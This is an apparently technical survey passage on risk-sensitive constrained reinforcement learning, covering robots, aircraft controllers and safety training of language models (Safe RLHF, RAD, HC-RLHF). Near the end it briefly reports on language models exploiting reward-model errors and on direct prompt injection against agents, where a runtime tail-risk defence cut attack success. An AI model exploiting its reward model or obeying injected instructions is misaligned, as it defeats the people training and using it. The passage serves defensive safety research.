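Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ ρ_{p∼μ}(E[Q(S′, A′) | p]),

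where p is one possible model. They treat reward in the same way, with the signs reversed, so risk aversion enters both the objective and the constraint.

Suppose policy B is tested under five equally likely models, in which the road is blocked with probability 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 9%. B's mean costs under them are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. Queeney and Benosman use the Wang transform, the normal-based weighting from earlier sections, with a caution parameter of 0.75. Applied here, it weights the models at about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, from worst to best, which gives a risk of 13.8 instead of the plain average of 10.

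B would still meet a budget of 25, even though one episode in twenty has a cost of 200. The risk measure is applied to uncertainty about the model, while random outcomes within each model are still averaged. The method therefore protects the average cost against model error but does not limit the tail of the cost distribution.

Their main theorem says that the problem is equivalent to distributionally robust constrained learning:

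maximise min over β in U⁺ of E_{p∼β}[return under p]
subject to max over β in U of E_{p∼β}[cost under p] ≤ d.

U⁺ and U are sets of reweightings of μ, and the choice of risk measure determines their size. The proof uses the axioms of translation invariance and positive homogeneity to move the immediate cost and the discount inside ρ. The envelope formula then turns ρ into a maximum over reweightings. Because μ treats each state and action separately, the maxima at individual steps combine into one maximum over whole models. The resulting Bellman operator is a contraction with factor γ, so repeated updates converge for a fixed policy.

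Treating each state separately also makes the guarantee pessimistic, because the worst case can combine a heavy robot in one state with a light robot in the next, whereas a real robot's unknown mass stays the same. Reweighting μ cannot add a model that has zero probability under μ, so the choice of μ determines which errors the theorem covers.

### Training without an adversary

Solving the robust problem directly would mean searching for the worst models throughout training. Queeney and Benosman avoid this by making small changes to recorded experience. If the robot moved from s to s′, the algorithm generates five alternative next states,

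s + (s′ − s)(1 + x),

with a separate random x for each coordinate, between −0.2 and 0.2. If a joint turned by 10 degrees, for example, the alternatives have it turning by between 8 and 12. The algorithm computes the cost estimate that follows from each alternative, sorts the five estimates and averages them with the weights above. It does the same for reward, with the largest weight on the lowest estimate. All the data can come from one training environment, and the rest of the learning algorithm stays as it was.

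These five alternatives change the size of a movement by up to 20% but never reverse it, and a coordinate that didn't change stays fixed in all of them. They therefore don't cover errors such as a sideways slip during a perfectly straight step.

The experiments used five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking and running with a two-legged walker, and walking and running with a four-legged robot. Each episode had 1,000 steps, and a step incurred a cost of 1 if it broke a limit on the cart's position or on the speed or angle of the joints. The budget for mean cost was 100. The tests changed the pole's length by up to 25%, the walker's torso length by up to two-thirds and the four-legged robot's torso density by up to half. Each method had five trained policies per task, and each policy ran for ten test episodes in each altered environment. The table gives reward and cost relative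 to standard safe reinforcement learning.

| Method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perturbed transitions, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Perturbed transitions, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
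| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of the improvement came from perturbing the transitions, which raised the share of safe policies by 23 percentage points even with a plain average. The coherent risk measure added another 6 points. Training against an adversary produced policies that were about as safe, but during training the adversary replaced the agent's action with a harmful one 5% of the time, which would be dangerous on a physical robot.

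Domain randomisation worked well when it varied the parameter that the tests would change, but it was hardly better than standard training when it varied friction or the pole's mass instead. Queeney and Benosman's method used no information about which parameter would change. However, they chose its perturbation size after comparing four sizes on two of the tasks, so the tests were not completely new to the method. Larger perturbations made policies safer but reduced their reward.

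Even with the risk measure, one policy in five exceeded its budget. The theorem covers only reweightings of μ and assumes an exact solution, so this result doesn't contradict it. The theorem doesn't establish whether shortening a walker's torso to one-third of its normal length amounts to such a reweighting.

### Caution as a setting on a walking robot

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested a distributional critic on ANYmal, a physical four-legged robot. The critic predicts quantiles of the return, and the algorithm applies the Wang transform to them to compute the value of each state. The degree of caution is an input to the policy, so an operator can change it while the robot walks. Risk is a setting of the objective, with no separate cost or budget. Because the transform applies to predicted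 future rewards but not to rewards the robot has just received, the objective is neither static nor nested risk.

The researchers commanded the robot to walk up a step at 1.2 metres per second and counted refusals, failed attempts and successes over 45 tries. The table converts their percentages into counts. The percentages imply eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one, although the paper's text reverses these numbers.

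| Setting | 27 cm step: refused, failed, climbed | 41 cm step: refused, failed, climbed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Neutral | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0 |

On the higher step, which the robot never managed to climb, caution prevented almost all failed attempts: the risk-averse robot failed once and the risk-seeking robot seven times. If the setting had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 200 experiments. On the lower step, the risk-averse robot failed four times and the risk-seeking robot three times. That is too few failures to rank the two settings, but there is no sign that caution made the robot safer there. A hesitant attempt may be worse than either refusing the step or climbing it decisively.

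### A constraint on the tail of return

Two years later, Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, applied a CVaR constraint to locomotion on a physical Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot. They maximise mean return and require the mean of the worst fraction α of returns to stay above a threshold, which is a moving average of the current policy's VaR. Because the CVaR of returns never exceeds their VaR, the policy usually keeps violating the constraint once training levels off, and the multiplier rises to its preset maximum. The constraint then acts as a fixed extra weight on bad episodes and does not hold the policy to a chosen limit on harm.

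The simulated tests covered eight changes, including delayed commands, rough ground, pushes and altered friction. The most cautious policy, with α = 0.05, did best on four. With faulty velocity readings or delayed commands, its mean and tail returns were nearly twice those of PPO without a constraint. A policy with α = 0.25 did best with altered friction and with outdated observations, and PPO did best with changed motor gains and on a slope.

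The hardware trials used flat ground, a ramp, and turf with soft cones hidden underneath. The table gives the success rates.

| Policy | Flat | Ramp | Turf |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 100% | 55% | 85% |
| α = 0.25 | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| PPO | 100% | 30% | 55% |

Zeng and Dixit report 15 runs for each entry, but rates such as 55% and 85% are possible with 20 runs and not with 15. If there were 20, the most cautious policy failed three times on the turf and PPO failed nine times. The 95% confidence interval for the cautious policy's success rate there is then 62% to 97%. Its failures on the ramp were also milder, because it could not climb in 30% of runs, while PPO tended to lose its balance.

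An algorithm can also select the robot's level of caution. It tries each policy, then increasingly picks the one with the highest observed reward plus an allowance for uncertainty. In seven trials on each surface, it settled on the highest-reward policy within about two minutes on flat ground and the ramp. On the turf, it eliminated the α = 0.05 policy, under which the robot had stayed upright most often but earned the least reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the selection does not account for the risk of running a policy. A designer could use a risk measure for the selection too, but estimating the tail of a distribution takes far more than two minutes of walking.

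*UPPS-RL*, Yang's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, instead trains a second network to estimate danger as a simulated quadruped walks. The estimate is used to adjust the caution of a policy like Schneider and colleagues', and when it exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes control. Yang reports far fewer catastrophic failures on steps, pits, slopes and rough ground, all in simulation. Risk is again an adjustable setting, and Yang avoids constraints during training because they can restrict exploration and lead to worse policies.

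### Aircraft and drones

In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2023), Seres, Liu and van Kampen, also at Delft, trained controllers for a validated computer model of a Cessna Citation II research aircraft. They worked entirely in simulation, with ideal sensors, and included risk aversion in the objective. They trained ten agents of each kind, and the standard deviation of return was 177 for ordinary soft actor-critic, 32 with a distributional critic, and 31 with a distributional critic and risk aversion. Learning a distribution therefore made training much more consistent, and risk aversion made almost no further difference to this measure.

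Risk aversion changed the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, when the wings start to lose lift. Both controllers were commanded to raise the nose to 45 degrees, which the aircraft could not reach without stalling. The risk-neutral controller made the aircraft oscillate and lose altitude, while the risk-averse one followed the command only partly and kept the aircraft climbing steadily. The demonstration is encouraging, but it covers a single manoeuvre and gives no failure rate.

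Seres and colleagues argue that safety does not depend on whether the critic's uncertainty comes from random outcomes or from lack of experience. The source of the uncertainty does affect how far a designer can trust the result, because a learned distribution does not show how little data it is based on.

In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023) use distributional reinforcement learning to steer a nano quadcopter through cluttered surroundings with an adaptive level of caution. *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* (2023) is closer to Queeney and Benosman's approach. It optimises against a set of possible distributions of model error. In simulation, a simplified quadcopter kept a safe margin from its constraint.

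### How many runs can rule out a rare failure

Robot trials can show that a policy transfers to one real machine, but measuring rare failures takes many more runs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, this chance must be at most 5% when p = 0.01:

n ≥ log(0.05)/log(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

so the robot needs 299 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 473. Twenty successes out of twenty, as on Zeng and Dixit's flat ground, rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

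If each run lasts 80 seconds, as in the turf trials, 299 runs take 6.6 hours of walking, plus the time to reset the robot. That is feasible in a laboratory, but the result applies only to the policy, machine and conditions tested. Retraining the policy or moving to wetter ground requires a new set of runs. The calculation also counts a stumble the same as a fall onto a bystander. Estimating CVaR requires measuring how severe each failure was as well, and with 20 runs, the worst tenth is two runs.

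## Risk limits in the training of language models

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as its state and the response as its action. Other neural networks score each response for helpfulness and harmfulness, and researchers use these scores in place of a simulator's reward and cost. The harmfulness score serves as the cost Z, although it can be negative. Most methods limit its mean, but a recent one compares whole distributions.

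### Safe RLHF and its limit on mean cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers first train the model to imitate good example responses, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns a score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is

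1/(1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))),

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to a preference of 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The penalty makes it harder for the language model to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, so that harmful responses should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

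The original aim was a cost of at most 0 for every response. Since this is hard to guarantee, Dai and colleagues limited the mean cost instead and used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. Negative costs make a limit on the mean especially weak, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 95% of responses have a cost of −3 and the other 5% have a cost of 40, the mean is −0.85, which meets a limit of 0 even though the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 18.5.

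Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before this training and 2.45% after, and human ratings of helpfulness also rose. The adjustable multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalties. The constraint accounts for only part of the improvement, because the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the later rounds. The result is good evidence that this kind of training makes harmful responses less frequent, but it does not show how severe the remaining ones were.

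### Dominance over a reference model

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a stronger requirement, which they call Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). They compare the trained model's costs with those of a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned one. Let Q(u) and Q_ref(u) be the quantile functions of the trained model's costs and the reference's. The trained model is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if

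Q(u) ≤ Q_ref(u) for every u.

Equivalently, the trained model is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. Its risk is then no higher under any spectral measure, whose weights h(u) are never negative:

ρ(Z) − ρ(Z_ref) = ∫₀¹ h(u)(Q(u) − Q_ref(u)) du ≤ 0.

A designer who can achieve dominance therefore doesn't have to choose a spectral measure first. But dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, including A and B from the earlier sections. B's cost is lower than A's at every quantile level up to 0.95 (0 against 10) and higher above that level (200 against 10), so neither dominates the other. Yet the earlier comparison of their CVaRs showed that A is at least as safe as B under every spectral measure. First-order dominance is thus sufficient but not necessary for lower spectral risk.

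Dominance over a reference is also a relative standard. If the reference model has a CVaR of 60, a model that dominates it may still have a CVaR of 59.

### The constraint that RAD enforces

Exact dominance is difficult to train for, so RAD measures how far the trained model's quantiles lie below the reference's and requires a total gap of at least κ:

∫₀¹ w(u)(Q_ref(u) − Q(u))₊ du ≥ κ.

The weights w(u) express the designer's attitude to risk. The tested versions include equal weights, CVaR weights at α = 0.1, and weights that rise with u linearly, as a power or exponentially. Another version uses the Wang transform, but the published formula uses the transform itself as the weight instead of its slope. With that formula, at the setting used in the experiments, the worst responses get only about 1.45 times the average weight.

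This constraint doesn't imply dominance, because the positive part (·)₊ discards every quantile at which the trained model is worse. With equal weights, B has a gap of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 when A is the reference, and A has a gap of 0.05 × 190 = 9.5 when B is the reference, so each would pass a test of κ = 9 against the other. Suppose training lowers the cost of 95% of responses by 20 and raises the cost of the worst 5% by 1,000. The gap is 19 with equal weights and 10 with CVaR weights, so the change satisfies both versions of the constraint at κ = 10, even though it raises CVaR by 490.

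Chittepu and colleagues prove that spectral risk falls by at least κ if the reverse gap, the part where the trained model is worse, is zero. They say it typically approaches zero near the end of training, but report only the difference between the two gaps. A designer could restore the guarantee by removing the positive part, which would make the constraint directly limit spectral risk relative to the reference.

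### The optimal-transport surrogate and its gradient

Training with this constraint requires computing how the gap changes with the model's weights. Chittepu and colleagues express the gap as an optimal-transport problem, which looks for the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Moving probability from a cost x under the trained model to a cost y under the reference incurs a penalty of (y − x)₊ per unit of probability. One optimal plan matches costs of equal rank, and its total penalty is the unweighted gap.

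The minimum-cost plan can change abruptly when a cost changes slightly. The algorithm therefore adds a small reward for spreading probability over several matches, which makes the problem smooth. It then solves the problem with Sinkhorn iterations, which alternately rescale the rows and columns of a table of matches until both have the correct totals.

The gradient combines two effects: how the gap changes with each quantile, and how each quantile changes with the policy. Let qᵢ be the N stored quantiles and ψ the gradient of the log probability of a response. The estimate is

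E[Σᵢ gᵢ 1(Z ≤ qᵢ) ψ],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Apart from the smoothing, gᵢ is w(uᵢ)/N if qᵢ is below the reference quantile and 0 if it is above. The constraint thus puts almost no direct pressure on the quantiles where the trained model has become worse than the reference.

An exact formula would also divide each term by the probability density of cost at qᵢ, but Chittepu and colleagues leave this out because the density is unknown. With equal weights and every quantile below the reference, the exact gradient would penalise each response in proportion to its cost. Their approximation penalises it by rank, so the worst response in a batch gets the same penalty whether its cost is 50 or 500. With CVaR weights, the penalty is constant up to the 90th percentile and then rises with rank through the worst tenth. Using ranks could help if the size of a score is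 unreliable, but it makes the penalty less sensitive to extreme harm.

### Results for RAD

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data. BeaverTails, a collection of human preferences, supplied the data for the reward and cost models. RAD used κ = 10. The reference model's mean cost was about 0, so Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 on mean cost to make the comparison fair. They trained each version three times.

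On the BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model classified 55% of the supervised model's responses and 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe. The table gives this percentage for each version of RAD, then that version's helpfulness relative to Safe RLHF, as scored by the reward model. The last column covers HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. On these prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

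| RAD weights | Safe responses | Helpfulness | HarmBench: won, lost against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | similar | 38.0%, 39.8% |
| VaR, smoothed | 88% | lower | 39.6%, 31.8% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 97% | lower | 28.6%, 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | lower | 34.2%, 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | similar | 24.7%, 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | similar | 30.4%, 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | similar | 28.0%, 19.9% |

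Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than the baselines, but in their results the equal-weight and VaR versions produce fewer on average than Safe RLHF. The power and exponential versions perform best overall, with more safe responses, similar helpfulness and a clear lead on HarmBench. The CVaR version's lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between training runs.

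The reported differences in spectral risk allow a better comparison than the share of safe responses, which is a poor measure of the tail. Relative to the supervised model, the CVaR version reduced CVaR by about 68% more than Safe RLHF did, and reduced mean cost by about 8% less. CVaR weights should produce this trade-off, and the CVaR result is large compared with the variation between runs.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the constraint. The Safe RLHF runs used PPO with a critic, while RAD used a different gradient method without a critic. RAD with equal weights would be a better control because it differs from the CVaR version only in its weights, but Chittepu and colleagues do not report CVaR for the equal-weight version.

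### High confidence about the mean

A method from 2025 also adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean cost, but for a different purpose. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, wanted to avoid accepting a model whose mean cost only appears to meet the limit because of a lucky sample. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a model under a deliberately cautious estimate of mean cost, then tests it on prompts kept out of training. With m test prompts, a sample mean Z̄ and a sample standard deviation s, the upper confidence bound is

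Z̄ + t s/√m,

where t depends on the confidence level and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large m. The method returns the model only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

The model above with costs of −3 and 40 has a standard deviation of 9.4. With 4,000 test prompts its bound is about −0.85 + 0.19 = −0.66, so it passes a limit of 0 despite a CVaR of 18.5. More test data shrinks the added term towards zero. In the Cantelli constraint described earlier, the multiple of the standard deviation depends on α, not on the amount of data. For α = 0.1 the multiple is 3, which gives this model a score of about 27. HC-RLHF guards against error in estimating the mean but gives no protection against a bad tail once the mean is well known.

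In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose mean cost exceeded the limit. At 95% confidence, this rules out failure rates above 9.5%, which is just enough to support the claim that the rate is at most 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe models. In single runs with stricter limits, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but people trying to evade safeguards would send different ones.

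### Constraints and cautious objectives

Much of the other work on risk in language-model training has no separate risk limit. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR as the objective to reduce rare toxic or negative text from GPT-2 and GPT-J. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) adds a nested risk measure to direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

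*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also maximises CVaR but makes α an input, so that a user can choose the level of caution after training. In the main experiments, which used the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70M, one adjustable model nearly matched separate models trained for each α. On a task based on Safe RLHF, its mean safety score over the worst fifth of responses was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained at that level and −2.83 for the original model.

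The benefit of adjusting α depended on the task. On the safety task, a model trained for the worst tenth scored 9.14 when tested at α = 0.8, better than the 8.74 of a model trained at α = 0.9, so less caution did not help. On the task of writing positive film reviews, the corresponding scores were 0.79 and 0.89, so caution lowered the score.

Liu and colleagues' objective computes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. This is the averaging error described earlier for robots, with prompts in place of starting states, and it can understate the CVaR of all responses taken together. The limitation is serious because harm from language models depends heavily on the prompt. RAD avoids it by pooling costs across prompts.

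Risk measures also have uses unrelated to safety. *RiskPO* (2025) applies them to training on tasks with checkable answers, and *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an exponential objective to encourage exploration.

Even methods with a safety constraint mostly limit the mean cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many earlier works relax a limit on each response to one on expected cost. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the multiplier updates to reduce oscillation, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation, without changing the model's weights. None of the works discussed in this section reports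 a frontier model developer training with a tail-risk constraint.

### Errors in the learned cost

In Safe RLHF, the cost model used for evaluation correctly ranked 70.44% of response pairs and correctly classified 85.83% of responses as safe or harmful. These are averages over all responses, so accuracy on the most harmful ones may differ.

Even a constant error rate becomes a problem when harm is rare. Suppose the cost model classifies 85.83% of both harmful and harmless responses correctly, and 2.45% of responses are harmful. Out of 10,000 responses, it correctly flags about 210 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 1,380 harmless ones, so 87% of the flagged responses are false alarms. If many of the false alarms have high scores, a CVaR constraint mostly trains the language model to avoid harmless responses that the cost model misclassifies. The roughly 35 harmful responses that the cost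 model misses have negative costs and may fall outside the measured tail. Training can make such misses more common because it favours any response with a low score.

The size of a score is also hard to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, differences in score reflect how consistently people rank one response as more harmful than another. If everyone agrees that an insult and instructions for a weapon are each worse than a polite reply, the two gaps in score can be equally large. CVaR averages the scores as if they measured severity. Exact first-order dominance still holds after any increasing rescaling of the costs, which is an advantage here, but RAD's gap can change.

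Finding the worst tenth of all responses requires comparing costs across prompts, and these comparisons are even less reliable. People compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the cost of every response to that prompt leaves the pairwise loss unchanged. The safety labels in Safe RLHF limit such shifts by fixing the zero point. HC-RLHF and RAD train their cost models with the standard pairwise loss alone, so the loss does not determine whether a cost of 5 on one prompt is worse than a cost of 3 on another.

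Independent judges offer a partial check. The HarmBench results did not use RAD's cost model, and Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model as a judge. But picking the less harmful of two responses does not show how much less harmful it is. Liu and colleagues call reward and cost models imperfect proxies and recommend human evaluation, which would be most useful for responses at the two ends of the cost scale.

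### From single responses to agents

RLHF usually treats a whole response as a single step, as the HC-RLHF paper notes, and Dai and colleagues considered only single-turn conversations. With one step, static and nested risk are the same and there is no earlier cost to track. The results on accumulated cost therefore have little bearing on these experiments.

Risk limits also matter when a language model acts as an agent that browses websites, runs code or sends messages over many steps. The model can read a record of its earlier actions, but the record may not show how much harm those actions did. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) trains web agents with Lagrangian budgets for several costs and adds a CVaR loss for failures such as broken page transitions and rejected forms. The budgets are constraints, but the CVaR loss only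 makes the objective more risk-averse.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, include the accumulated cost in the agent's state, but apply their limit while the agent runs instead of during training. Before each step, their system samples possible outcomes of the proposed action, scores them with fixed rules and a language model, and computes a spectral risk, which it compares with what remains of a budget for the whole task. In one set of tests with Llama3-70B, the system reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker adds malicious instructions to the user's request, from 87.75% to 43.50%. The best of the other defences reduced it to 71.25%.

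Checking one step at a time does not limit the tail of the total cost. Suppose the budget is 100 and each of twenty steps costs 200 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing. The CVaR of a single step at α = 0.1 is 40, so every step passes the check until harm occurs. Yet about a third of tasks exceed the budget, and the CVaR of their total cost is more than 200. Limiting the risk of the whole task would require predicting all the remaining cost, as a distributional safety critic does.
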